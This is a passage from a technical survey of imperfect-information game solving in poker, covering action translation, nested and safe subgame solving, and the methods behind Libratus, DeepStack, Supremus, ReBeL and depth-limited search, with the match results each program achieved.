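A program whose blueprint contains only bets of half the pot and the full pot still needs a response when the opponent bets three quarters of the pot. Such a bet is called an off-tree action because it isn't in the game tree that the program solved. For years the standard method was action translation, in which the program treats the bet as one of the sizes in its blueprint and uses the blueprint's response to that size. All the leading programs at the Annual Computer Poker Competition did this. Nested subgame solving, which Brown and Sandholm introduced alongside reach solving, instead computes a response to the exact bet.

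### How an opponent profits from rounding

The simplest kind of translation treats a bet as the nearest size in the blueprint. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, studied a version that several competition programs used, which compares bets by their ratio. Suppose the pot holds $40, each player has $980 left, and the blueprint includes only a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet. The boundary is √(40 × 980), or about $198, so the program treats a bet of $197 as a bet of $40. An opponent who knows this can bet $60 with strong hands and $20 with weak ones. The program responds to both bets in the same way, so the opponent wins larger pots and loses smaller ones.

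To use this trick, an opponent only has to know which bets the program treats alike, not how it plays its cards. Schnizlein and colleagues could estimate those groupings accurately within 100 hands.

They also wrote an opponent that ignores its own cards. It checks or calls until the flop, then folds if the program bets. Otherwise it makes the largest bet the program will treat as pot-sized, and on the turn it makes the smallest bet the program will treat as all-in. By then the program is using a strategy for a much smaller pot, so it folds too often. This opponent won $27.01 a hand in a game with a $2 big blind. That is about 13,500 mbb/h, eighteen times the average loss of a player who folds every hand.

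Schnizlein and colleagues proposed choosing at random between the two nearest sizes, with the closer one more likely. Against this version, the card-blind opponent lost $5.66 a hand. Another opponent, which bet more with its best quarter of hands and less with the rest, still won $1.50 a hand, down from $5.42. In Leduc hold'em, random translation lowered exploitability in all 16 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. With a $1 ante, the exploitability of a program whose strategy covered only pot-sized and all-in bets fell from $1.44 to $0.92 a hand in one seat and from $1.04 to $0.93 in the other.

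### The pseudo-harmonic mapping

Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, replaced these rules of thumb with a formula derived from simplified poker games. Let x be the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and let A and B be the nearest sizes in the abstraction below and above it. The program treats the bet as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

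and as B otherwise. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives the example of a bet of 100 into a pot of 500, when the nearest sizes are a check and a quarter of the pot. Here x = 0.2, A = 0 and B = 0.25, so the program treats the bet as a check one time in six and as a quarter-pot bet otherwise.

A game with a single bet shows where the formula comes from. The opponent holds either a certain winner or a certain loser and bets x into a pot of 1. The program should call with probability 1/(1 + x), because a bluff then breaks even, winning 1 when the program folds and losing x when it calls. For a bet of three quarters of the pot, the right calling frequency is 4/7. A program that knows only half-pot and pot-sized bets has calling frequencies of 2/3 and 1/2 for those. The formula gives f(0.75) = 3/7, and

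3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7,

which is exactly right.

In hold'em, however, play continues after the call. The pot is now 2.5 times its earlier size, but the program plays as if it were either 2 or 3 times that size, and later bets can add to the error. Ganzfried and Sandholm found the mapping much less exploitable than earlier mappings and about as successful against programs from the 2012 competition, but it doesn't correct the program's error about the size of the pot.

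Professionals took advantage of this in 2015, when Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon program that used the pseudo-harmonic mapping, played 80,000 hands against four of them. It lost by about 92 mbb/h, a margin statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. In one hand that Ganzfried describes, Claudico treated a raise as smaller than it was, then played as if it had put in about 7,000 of its 20,000 chips when it had put in close to 10,000. It folded an ace and a four of the same suit before the flop. Calling would have been profitable with a 25% chance of winning, and Claudico had about a 33% chance against the opponent's pair of nines. In another hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the abstraction. Claudico had about a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, and did so. It later folded a strong hand after putting in three quarters of its stack.

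Doug Polk, one of the professionals, agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pots had been as small as the program assumed. Ganzfried argues that a different mapping would not have solved the problem, because an abstraction small enough to solve will always have gaps between its bet sizes. Claudico used the true pot size when it recomputed its river strategy, but it made both mistakes before the river. Some programs from the University of Alberta made bets they would not otherwise have made to try to correct the difference between the assumed and true pot sizes, but this has its own drawback.

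### Solving from the new bet onwards

Brown and Sandholm describe two forms of nested solving, which they call inexpensive and expensive. The inexpensive form solves only the subgame that begins immediately after the off-tree bet. The program takes its own range from the strategy it has followed so far and picks a few bet sizes for the rest of the hand. It then builds a gadget game, in which the alternative payoff for each of the opponent's hands is an estimate of what the opponent could have earned with that hand by choosing the best action in the blueprint's abstraction instead of the off-tree bet.

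Suppose an opponent with a certain hand would earn an average of 40 chips by checking, 60 by betting half the pot and 50 by betting the full pot. If the opponent instead bets three quarters of the pot, the alternative payoff for this hand is 60, the highest of the three values. For a weaker hand that would earn 10, −5 and −20 from the same three actions, it is 10. The solver looks for a strategy that keeps each hand's average earnings at or below its alternative payoff, so that the opponent gains nothing by choosing a bet size outside the blueprint.

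The program adds the solution to its blueprint, which now has a branch for the new bet. If the opponent makes another off-tree bet later in the hand, the program repeats the procedure inside the subgame it just solved, using the enlarged blueprint.

Using the value from before the bet also accounts for gifts. If the new bet is worth only 55 to the first hand, the opponent has given up 5 chips by not betting half the pot. Reach solving would add this gift to the 55, giving the same alternative payoff of 60.

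Strict safety would require the opponent's best-response values against an existing strategy for play after the bet, but the blueprint has no such strategy. The program could construct one by action translation and then compute a best response to it. Brown and Sandholm rejected this method because it is slow and, since translation is so exploitable, likely to work badly.

They therefore use the estimated values described in the previous section, whose guarantee depends on the size of the errors. An estimate will be too low if the missing bet is much better for the opponent than anything in the abstraction. Brown and Sandholm found that a few near-optimal bet sizes were generally enough to keep the estimates close. In the example above, a bet of three quarters of the pot would substantially weaken the guarantee only if it were worth well over 60 chips to the first hand.

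### Solving from the decision before the bet

Unsafe solving cannot start after the bet, because it needs the opponent's range at that point. The blueprint never makes the bet, so the range is undefined. A gadget game avoids this problem by using the opponent's values instead of a range.

The form that needs more computation starts further back, at the opponent's decision, where the blueprint still supplies a range. The program adds the new bet to the opponent's options and solves everything that can follow. The solution includes how often the opponent should make the new bet with each hand and how the program should reply. Safe methods can start from this point too.

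Most of this extra work goes into situations that can no longer arise. The opponent has already bet three quarters of the pot, but the program must also recompute its replies to a check, a half-pot bet and every other option. If the off-tree bet is the first action of the hand, the program has to solve the whole game again.

### Exploitability with one missing bet size

Brown and Sandholm compared these methods in a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the flop round. Players can bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, with at most one bet before the flop and three on the flop. One player uses all three sizes, while the other has a blueprint without the 0.75 bet. In the nested versions, this second player responds to a 0.75 bet by solving the rest of the game without further 0.75 bets, and solves again if the opponent makes another one. Neither player groups hands. The table gives the exploitability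 of the player with the smaller abstraction.

| Method | Where solving starts | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmonic translation | No solving | 1,465 |
| 2014 gadget | After the bet | 150.2 |
| Reach-maxmargin | Before the bet | 149.2 |
| Unsafe solving | Before the bet | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | After the bet | 122.0 |
| Reach-maxmargin | After the bet | 119.1 |

When the program uses translation, a perfect opponent wins more from it than from a player who folds every hand, even though the program lacks only one bet size and has the sizes on either side of it. Every form of nested solving removes about nine tenths of this exploitability. Neither player groups hands, so coarse treatment of the cards cannot explain the difference.

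The experiment gives less evidence about whether safe solving is better than unsafe solving. Reach-maxmargin beats unsafe solving by 29 mbb/h when it starts after the bet, but the two are almost equal when both start before it. The advantage therefore seems to come from the starting point, and Brown and Sandholm do not explain why the larger computation gives a worse result. Their later paper on Libratus reports only 148 for "unsafe" and 119 for "safe" nested solving, which hides this difference.

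Maxmargin also did better here than the 2014 gadget, although Brown and Sandholm had found the reverse when they used estimated values with grouped hands. The estimates were probably more accurate in this game because the blueprint distinguished every hand, which is also why Brown and Sandholm did not test distributional payoffs. Gifts lowered exploitability by only another 2.9 mbb/h.

Some of the remaining exploitability may come from sources other than the replies. The player with the smaller abstraction never bets 0.75 of the pot, and it plays the start of each hand from a blueprint computed as if the opponent could not make that bet either. Brown and Sandholm do not report how much these limits add to exploitability, so we cannot tell from the result of 119.1 how close the replies were to the best possible ones. In full no-limit hold'em, an opponent can also choose from thousands of bet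 sizes missing from the blueprint, including bets far larger than the pot, and the program takes its values from a blueprint that groups hands.

### How Libratus combined the parts

Libratus used nested solving in the full game. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe the program's three parts: a blueprint, a solver that runs during play and a procedure that extends the blueprint overnight.

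The blueprint distinguishes every hand in the first two betting rounds and includes many bet sizes there. It sorts the 55 million possible hands on the turn into 2.5 million groups and the 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. Libratus computed this strategy with a version of CFR that samples the game and often skips actions that have done badly so far, which made it about three times as fast. Libratus never plays the blueprint's strategy for the last two rounds and uses it only to estimate what each of the opponent's hands is worth.

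When play reaches the turn, Libratus solves the rest of the hand without grouping any cards, and it solves again after each later bet by the opponent. It starts earlier if neither player can bet or raise further. The gadget games use estimated values and add gifts to them.

The first of these solves is unsafe. In the notes to an earlier online version of the paper, Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain that Libratus uses unsafe solving once, on reaching the turn, and safe methods afterwards, because unsafe solving works well in some situations and requires less precomputed information. The later gadget games build on the first solution, so an error in it can carry over. The paper's "provable safety guarantee" for nested solving is the bound that depends on the accuracy of the estimates, so it does not rule out Libratus being more exploitable than its blueprint.

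At the first solve of each hand, Libratus also raises or lowers all its bet sizes by a random percentage of up to 8%, so opponents keep facing sizes they have not studied.

Before the turn, Libratus usually still rounds the opponent's bets to a size in the blueprint, whereas DeepStack avoids rounding by computing its replies during play in every round. The overnight procedure reduces Libratus's rounding errors. Each day of the 2017 match, Libratus picked three first-round bet sizes based on how often the professionals had used them and how far they were from sizes in the blueprint. It computed strategies for these sizes overnight and added those that had converged well enough by morning. The new strategies approximate equilibrium play and do not target particular opponents, so they also help against other players who bet the same amounts.

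Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus with and without nested solving against Baby Tartanian8, their program that had won the 2016 competition. Playing only its blueprint, Libratus lost by 8 mbb/h (95% confidence interval ±15). With nested solving, but betting only sizes that Baby Tartanian8 knew, it won by 59 (±28). This restriction prevented Libratus from profiting simply by betting unfamiliar amounts, which Baby Tartanian8 handled by translation. Without the restriction, Libratus won by 63 (±28). Most of the gain therefore came from Libratus's improved strategy on the turn and river, and little from Baby Tartanian8's use of translation.

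### The 2017 match

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. Les and Kim had also played against Claudico. The four shared $200,000 in prize money, of which $120,000 depended on how well each did compared with the others. Libratus won by 147 mbb/h and beat each of the four players. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, calculated as if the hands were independent, although both sides adapted during the match.

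The result is strong evidence that Libratus played better than these professionals, but it does not measure exploitability. A match gives only a lower bound on exploitability, equal to what the opponents won. The professionals lost 147 mbb/h, and exploitability cannot be negative, so the bound provides no information. The match does suggest that people could not easily find large weaknesses within 20 days, since the four professionals had the skill and a financial reason to look for them. However, exploitability is a property of a fixed strategy, and Libratus changed its strategy overnight during the match.

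Earlier results also show that a program's winnings may reveal little about its weaknesses. Claudico's predecessor, Tartanian7, beat every opponent in the 2014 competition by a statistically significant margin, a year before professionals took advantage of Claudico's rounding. When Brown and Sandholm removed low-probability actions from the Libratus blueprint on the turn and river, its result against Baby Tartanian8 rose from −8 to 18 mbb/h (±21), but they note that this makes a strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable. To find out how much a program can lose, researchers need an opponent designed to beat it. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) proposes one called local best response, whose winnings give a lower bound on exploitability even for a program that translates bets at random.

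## Continual re-solving with learned values

Libratus played the first two rounds of most hands from a blueprint, rounding unfamiliar bets. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that has no blueprint. DeepStack re-solves before every action it takes and discards the new strategy after acting. This method is called continual re-solving, and several later programs build on it.

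### What DeepStack carries through a hand

The 2014 gadget needs two lists of numbers: the program's own range and the opponent's counterfactual value for each hand. DeepStack keeps these two lists and nothing else from its earlier computations. At the start of a hand, its range gives every pair of private cards the same probability, and the opponent's values come from a solution of the opening of the game. When DeepStack has to act, it builds a gadget game from the two lists and solves it with a variant of CFR. It then picks an action at random, using the probabilities for the cards it actually holds. Three rules keep the lists up to date:

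- When DeepStack acts, it multiplies the probability of each hand in its range by the probability of taking that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It replaces the opponent's values with those that the solution gives for the chosen action.
- When new cards appear on the table, DeepStack removes the hands they rule out and switches to the opponent's values that the last solution gives for those cards.
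- When the opponent acts, DeepStack changes nothing.

The third rule works even though a bet reveals a lot about the opponent's cards, because DeepStack does not need to track the opponent's range. The gadget game lets the opponent choose which hands to bring into the subgame, so DeepStack only needs values that are still suitable as alternative payoffs after the bet. As in nested solving, the values from before the bet are suitable because they are what the opponent could have earned by choosing the best action instead.

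Moravčík and colleagues set two general conditions on each stored value. It must be at least what the opponent can earn with that hand from the current public state, so that some strategy can hold the opponent to all the stored values at once. It must also be no more than the opponent could have earned by playing differently earlier, so that reaching it never makes the opponent better off. The value of the best available action meets both conditions, whichever action the opponent takes. Every branch can use this full value because the opponent can choose only one action, whereas gifts have to be divided among the cards that may follow them.

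### One hand, step by step

Suppose the blinds are 50 and 100 chips and DeepStack has the small blind. The table tracks three hands in DeepStack's range and two that the opponent might hold. The numbers are invented, and the values are the opponent's average winnings over the whole hand.

| Event | Kings : nine-eight : seven-two | Opponent's value with queens | Opponent's value with ace-five |
|---|---|---|---|
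| Start | 1 : 1 : 1 | +250 | −30 |
| DeepStack raises to 300 | 2 : 1 : 0 | +300 | −50 |
| Opponent calls | 2 : 1 : 0 | +300 | −50 |
| Flop is ten, seven, two | 2 : 1 : 0 | +350 | −120 |
| Opponent bets 450 | 2 : 1 : 0 | +350 | −120 |
| DeepStack calls | 1 : 1 : 0 | +400 | −400 |

DeepStack's first solution is to always raise with a pair of kings, raise half the time with nine-eight and fold seven-two. After the raise, kings are therefore twice as likely as nine-eight, and seven-two is ruled out. DeepStack updates the probability of every hand this way, whatever cards it actually holds. The opponent's call requires no update. When the flop is dealt, DeepStack switches to a new set of opponent values, which the first solution already contains because DeepStack always considers a call.

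The opponent then bets three quarters of the pot, a size that DeepStack did not consider. DeepStack builds a gadget game that starts after this bet, in which the opponent can terminate for 350 with queens or for −120 with ace-five. Suppose that, in the solution, an opponent who bets with ace-five makes DeepStack fold 45% of the time and wins 300. DeepStack calls 45% of the time, which costs the opponent an average of 400, and raises 10% of the time, after which the opponent folds and loses 750. The bet is then worth

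0.45 × 300 − 0.45 × 400 − 0.10 × 750 = −120,

exactly the limit. DeepStack calls, so it stores −400, the value for that branch. Its solution calls with nine-eight every time but with kings only half the time, so the two hands are now equally likely.

### Positions without a single value

Before the flop, solving to the end of the hand would mean solving almost the whole game. In the first two betting rounds, DeepStack instead looks ahead only to the end of the current round. On the turn, it solves the rest of the hand but groups similar hands on the river. On the river, it solves the rest without grouping hands.

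The same public state in poker can have many values because its value depends on both players' ranges, whereas a chess program can give a single score to the position where it stops searching. In the Play subgame of Coin Toss, for example, player 2 can win an average of $0 if the coin is Heads 50% of the time, $0.20 if it is Heads 60% of the time, and $0.80 if it is Heads 90% of the time.

Using the equilibrium values does not solve the problem. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors with the stakes doubled whenever either player chooses scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and all three choices are worth 0. A program that looks one move ahead finds a 0 after each choice, so it cannot work out these proportions.

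DeepStack therefore uses a neural network that takes the ranges as inputs. The search is CFR-D with this network in place of the subgame solver. The ranges change in every iteration, so DeepStack has to run the network again each time.

The network takes in the pot as a fraction of the players' stacks, the face-up cards and the two ranges. It returns a counterfactual value for every hand of each player, as a fraction of the pot. It does not need the betting history, since the pot and the ranges contain everything relevant from it. A final step enforces the rule that one player's winnings are the other's losses. It averages each player's values over that player's range, adds the two averages, and subtracts half the total from each of the players' values.

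To keep the network small, Moravčík and colleagues sort the hands into 1,000 groups and supply the probability of each group to it. This brings back some of the abstraction that DeepStack otherwise avoids, because the network must give similar hands related values. In *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Hopner and Loza Mencía (2018) compared this encoding with one that lists all 1,326 private hands separately. They trained on 80% of 300,000 solved games and tested on the rest. Removing the groups roughly halved the error, from 0.0297 to 0.0143. They did not test whether this improved play, and they used far fewer examples than DeepStack did.

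### Training the networks

DeepStack's two main networks cover the start of the turn and the start of the flop. Moravčík and colleagues trained the turn network first, on 10 million randomly generated turn games. They solved each game to the end of the hand without grouping cards, but allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets. This took more than 175 core-years of computation, spread over 6,144 processor cores.

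To train the flop network, the researchers then generated 1 million flop games and solved them only as far as the turn, where the first network supplied the values. A third network estimates the average of the flop network's values over all 22,100 possible flops, which speeds up decisions before the flop.

The training examples had to include unusual ranges, because CFR can produce very strange strategies before its average converges. To generate a range, Moravčík and colleagues ordered the hands by strength, split them into a stronger and a weaker half, and divided the probability between the halves at random. They repeated this within each half until every hand had its own probability.

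The average Huber loss on situations held back from training was 0.026 of the pot for the turn network and 0.034 for the flop network. Huber loss squares small errors and counts large ones in proportion to their size. The flop network's loss on its training examples was 0.008, which suggests that 1 million games were too few.

### The bound and what DeepStack leaves out

If the network's error is less than ε and each re-solve uses T iterations, Moravčík and colleagues prove that exploitability is less than

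k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The first term comes from the network and the second from stopping CFR early. Errors also accumulate during a hand. After d re-solves the detailed version of the bound is

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε,

with constants k and j. Since k grows with the number of information sets in the lookahead, and DeepStack uses only 1,000 or 2,000 iterations, the formula gives no useful figure for hold'em. Its value is in showing that better networks and longer computation lead towards equilibrium.

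The proof assumes that the lookahead contains every legal bet. DeepStack considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, which Moravčík and colleagues say voids the guarantee. If the opponent's best bet is missing, the stored values may be too low. But leaving out most bets shrinks the lookahead from as many as 10¹⁷ decision points to about 10⁷, few enough for one graphics card to solve in under five seconds.

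To estimate how much error this shortcut introduces, Moravčík and colleagues solved 100 random river situations with different sets of bets and compared the values with those from a longer computation that used nine bet sizes. With 1,000 iterations, the total error over all hands averaged 18.1 mbb/h with the same nine sizes and 25.5 mbb/h with only pot-sized and all-in bets. Most of the error was therefore present even with all nine sizes. This is reassuring about the river, but the test does not cover earlier rounds, where more betting follows.

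DeepStack departs from the theory in two other ways. One is that it stores the opponent's values from its own self-play, while the proof requires the opponent's best-response values. In smaller games, the self-play values generally led to less exploitable strategies. Moravčík and colleagues suggest that each inexact solution gives away a little value, and that the slightly lower self-play values compensate.

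DeepStack's other departure is to use an estimate of the opponent's range for its first action in a round, to speed up the largest computations. If the opponent has already acted in that round, the estimate affects only how often the gadget game deals each hand, which preserves the guarantee. If DeepStack acts first, the gadget game forces the opponent to enter the subgame 90% of the time, with a hand drawn from the estimated range. The guarantee is then lost if the estimate is wrong, much as in unsafe solving.

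### The match against professionals

In November and December 2016, 33 professional poker players from 17 countries played DeepStack online. The organizers asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the three best results. Only 11 players finished, but the group played 44,852 hands in total.

DeepStack won by 492 mbb/h, with a 95% confidence interval of ±220. Moravčík and colleagues also used AIVAT, which estimates and subtracts the effect of luck in the cards and of DeepStack's own random choices on each result. The adjustment averages zero, so it favours neither side. With AIVAT, the margin was 486 mbb/h and the interval narrowed to ±40.

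DeepStack's adjusted margin against the players who finished was 394 mbb/h, and it beat 10 of the 11 by a statistically significant amount. The exception was the best of them, who lost by 70 (±119). DeepStack took an average of 3 seconds per action, compared with 15 for its opponents, some of whom played several games at once.

The result leaves little doubt that DeepStack was better than this group. But its winning margin cannot be compared directly with the 147 mbb/h by which Libratus beat four specialists in two-player poker. DeepStack's opponents only had to describe themselves as professionals, and most had little money at stake. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, examined the published hands and found that many of the players deviated far from well-established strategy.

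### Supremus

Zarick and colleagues rebuilt DeepStack and tested it in 150,000 hands against Slumbot, a program that plays a fixed strategy and won the 2018 computer poker competition. The rebuilt program lost by 63 mbb/h. The 95% interval is about ±78, so it may not have been the weaker player, but it did not show the dominance that DeepStack's match against humans might suggest. The rebuilt program also differed from the original on the turn, where it used a river network because the original researchers had not published how they grouped river hands.

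Their own program, Supremus, uses DeepStack's method but carries it out more accurately. It has a value network for the end of every betting round except the last, so unlike DeepStack, it doesn't have to search through the river when it acts on the turn. The shorter lookahead leaves time to consider more bet sizes, six instead of three for its first action, not counting all-in. A new version of CFR, DCFR+, leaves the first 100 iterations out of the average strategy and gives later ones steadily more weight. Supremus runs entirely on a graphics card and completes 1,000 iterations on the flop in 0.8 seconds, more than six times as fast as DeepStack.

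Zarick and colleagues also used much more training data: 50 million river games, 20 million turn games and 5 million flop games. The flop network's error on new situations fell to 0.011, about a third of DeepStack's.

Over another 150,000 hands, Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/h (±86), a result 239 mbb/h better than the rebuilt DeepStack's. Supremus also uses continual re-solving, so the method itself had not caused the earlier loss. Zarick and colleagues did not test each improvement separately in matches, so it is unclear which mattered most.

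### ReBeL

DeepStack and Supremus learn from randomly generated situations, most of which would never arise in a real game. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. Their program, ReBeL, instead generates its training examples by playing against itself.

A public belief state combines a public state and both players' ranges into a single position. To see why this helps, imagine that the players cannot look at their cards. On each turn, a player announces how often they would take each action with every possible hand, and a referee who can see the cards chooses an action accordingly. Both players can always work out both ranges, so neither has information the other lacks. The strategic problem is the same as in ordinary poker if both players know each other's strategies. Each public belief state has a single equilibrium value, so a program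 can learn these values through self-play, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

ReBeL starts each training game by solving to the depth limit with its current network. It saves the resulting values as a training example, picks one of the solver's iterations at random, and uses that iteration's strategies to choose a position at the depth limit. It then solves again from there and repeats the process until the hand ends. One of the players takes a random action a quarter of the time, so that the examples include situations that good play would avoid.

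Brown and colleagues tested the training method in a version of hold'em that starts on the turn. A network trained on random ranges, without DeepStack's grouping of hands, learned nothing useful. ReBeL, trained through self-play, was about as hard to exploit as a strategy produced by 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game.

During a real match, ReBeL has no access to the opponent's strategy, so it cannot compute the opponent's actual range. Brown and colleagues show that it can still play safely without a gadget game. ReBeL picks a random iteration from its last solution, assumes both players used the strategies from that iteration, and starts the next computation from the resulting ranges.

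This works because playing the strategy from a randomly picked iteration is equivalent, on average, to playing the average strategy. In the earlier example of CFR-D in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who does not know which of the first three iterations the program picked faces each reply a third of the time, as in equilibrium. Unsafe solving always uses the same range and so gives the same reply, which an opponent can learn to predict.

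Brown and colleagues prove that this procedure approximates an equilibrium on average, with an error that depends on the network's accuracy and the number of iterations. The proof requires the program to use the same search algorithm in play as in training, and it does not cover the version they used in their main poker experiments. That version gives the network the ranges from the average strategy so far, which change less between iterations, and adjusts the outputs with a formula that nobody had proved sound. A version with the standard CFR-D algorithm lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 mbb/h (±6), while the unproven version won by 9 (±8).

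The unproven version also beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/h (±10). It beat Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals in the Libratus match, by 165 mbb/h (±135) over 7,500 hands, after a correction for luck with AIVAT. It averaged less than two seconds per hand in self-play. ReBeL did not group hands and used one value network for all rounds, though it still chose from a short list of bet sizes. Generating its training examples took 90 machines with eight graphics processors each.

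### Student of Games

*Student of Games* presents a program that also learns through self-play but keeps the gadget game. Unlike ReBeL, it can therefore search more deeply in play than it did in training. The team, which included several of DeepStack's developers, wanted one algorithm for poker, chess, Go and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player whose location is usually hidden.

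Its search begins with a very small tree. The program updates the strategies in this tree with CFR, adds promising new positions, and repeats the two steps until time runs out. The network estimates the values of positions and the probabilities of good actions, which help determine where the tree grows. During self-play, the program saves some of the positions the network evaluated and later solves them with a separate search. The results become training targets for the values, while complete games provide targets for the action probabilities.

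In hold'em, the program considers four or five actions at a time, choosing the bet sizes partly at random. It beat the 2019 version of Slumbot by 7 mbb/h (±3) over 3.1 million hands. Supremus and ReBeL won by much larger margins, but the three results are not a reliable ranking. The papers do not establish that all three programs faced the same version of Slumbot, and the size of a win depends on how well a program's style suits its opponent.

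The program beat the best existing Scotland Yard program but was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go, winning only 2 of 400 games in one Go comparison. The researchers attribute this weakness to CFR being less efficient than AlphaZero's search in games with no hidden information.

### Re-solving with policy networks

All of these programs need a probability or value for every hand a player might hold. This is practical with 1,326 possible two-card hands, but not in games such as Battleship, where players can hide their ships in a vast number of ways. Many programs for such games use a policy network, which directly returns the probability of each action in the current situation.

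Kubíček, Burch and Lisý combined policy networks with re-solving in *Look-ahead search on top of policy networks in imperfect information games* (2024). According to *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, their method trains extra components that let a program construct the subgame, then solves it with an algorithm such as CFR. It also uses a learned value function, as DeepStack does. But the program must build the complete subgame, which is often impossible in large games.

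The 2026 paper removes this step. Its program copies the blueprint's policy network and continues to train the copy during the game, starting from the current situation. A second network generates possible hidden states, such as arrangements of the opponent's ships. The program plays out the game from these states and increases the probability of actions that do well, a method known as policy-gradient learning.

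A small temporary network replaces the gadget's opening decision. For each sampled state, it outputs the probabilities that the opponent would terminate or continue. The value of terminating is the blueprint's estimated value, and the value of continuing is estimated from the sampled games. The program gives a sampled game less weight in training if the opponent would probably have terminated. The result should approach a solution of the gadget game without the program listing every possible state. But the safety guarantee applies only if training converges, and sampling errors can make the strategy worse before it does.

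The paper also describes a way to limit the damage from unsafe solving. Many policy-gradient methods include a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. If the program keeps the blueprint as its reference and applies the method to the whole game, the new strategy's exploitability is at most

ε + R√(4ε/η),

where ε is the blueprint's exploitability, R is the largest payoff and η is the strength of the penalty. This is a loose limit. With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and η = 0.2, the penalty used in the experiments, it comes to about 0.46. Solving subgames separately can also increase exploitability beyond the limit.

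The researchers measured exploitability in Leduc hold'em and small versions of Goofspiel and Battleship, with 2, 5 or 10 seconds of extra training per decision. Every method improved weak blueprints, and the gadget method improved them most. But with the strongest blueprints in Leduc and Goofspiel, the gadget method made the program slightly more exploitable. The researchers suspect that training was too short, the estimates were too noisy, and errors accumulated from one decision to the next.

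In larger versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, the researchers could compare programs only by having them play matches. Programs that continued training during play won more than 80% of Battleship games against programs that didn't, even though the latter were given the same amount of extra time to train their blueprints. Programs using unsafe solving often won more than those using the gadget method, possibly because the gadget method gives many sampled games little weight, which slows learning in the few seconds available.

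## Solving less than the whole subgame

Training DeepStack's value networks took more than a million core-hours. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) avoided most of that computation in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. When their search reaches its depth limit, it lets the opponent choose among a few ready-made strategies for the rest of the hand, so it can run on a laptop. In games with far more hidden information than poker, even a search of a few moves can involve too many states, and researchers have had to leave some out.

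### Several values for one position

Brown and colleagues explain their method with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors doubles the stakes. A program that looks only one move ahead fails at this game because it finds an expected value of 0 for every choice. These values are calculated as if the opponent would keep to the equilibrium mixture even if the program always played rock.

The search removes this assumption by giving the opponent one last decision at the depth limit. Suppose the opponent can continue with rock, paper or scissors. The table gives the program's winnings.

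| Program's choice | Opponent continues with rock | With paper | With scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The opponent must make the same choice in all states they cannot tell apart, so one choice covers all three rows. If the program plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, it earns p − 2s against rock, 2s − r against paper and 2r − 2p against scissors. To avoid losing, it needs p ≥ 2s ≥ r ≥ p. This means r = p = 2s, which gives the equilibrium mixture of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

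In hold'em, each option is a complete strategy for the remaining betting rounds. Even a short list of options allows many combinations because the opponent chooses separately at each information set where the search stops. Ten strategies and 100 such information sets give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

### Where the continuations come from

Brown and colleagues build the list of opponent strategies in two ways. One method starts with only the opponent's blueprint strategy. The program solves the depth-limited game, computes an approximate best response to its own solution, adds that response to the list and solves the game again.

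In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy earns 0 against the equilibrium mixture, so the solver may start with any of them, such as rock. The opponent's best response is paper, and adding it to the list of responses requires 2s ≥ r. Always playing scissors meets this condition but loses to rock. Adding rock also requires p ≥ 2s, but the program could still play paper every time. Adding scissors leaves only the equilibrium mixture.

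The other way is to bias the blueprint. For example, the program can multiply every folding probability by ten and rescale, so that an opponent who folded 10% of the time, called 60% and raised 30% now folds about 53% of the time. If the blueprint is an equilibrium, this change doesn't hurt the opponent against the other player's equilibrium strategy, because an equilibrium mixes only actions that do equally well against that strategy. But the opponent can use the biased version to exploit a program that departs from equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, three copies of the equilibrium mixture, each biased toward a different choice, are enough to make the program return to 40%, 40% and 20%.

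### What the theory requires

Brown and colleagues proved that two sets of values are enough to find an exact equilibrium strategy for the subgame, provided the program has followed an equilibrium strategy up to that point. The first set is what each of the opponent's hands could earn at the start of the subgame with a best response to that strategy. These values serve as the alternative payoffs in the 2014 gadget. The second set is what the equilibrium strategy would earn from every stopping point against each of the opponent's pure strategies, which never randomize. The opponent can reproduce any way of playing the rest of the hand by mixing pure strategies, so the program cannot do better than its equilibrium strategy. The conference version narrows the second requirement to pure strategies that are not dominated by others.

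A real program has only a blueprint and a short list of continuations. Because the blueprint is imperfect, some continuations may beat it, so the program avoids the positions where they apply more than it should. Brown and colleagues correct for this by lowering a continuation's values until it earns no more than the opponent's blueprint strategy would. Another remedy lets both players choose a continuation. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, also uses continuation choices.

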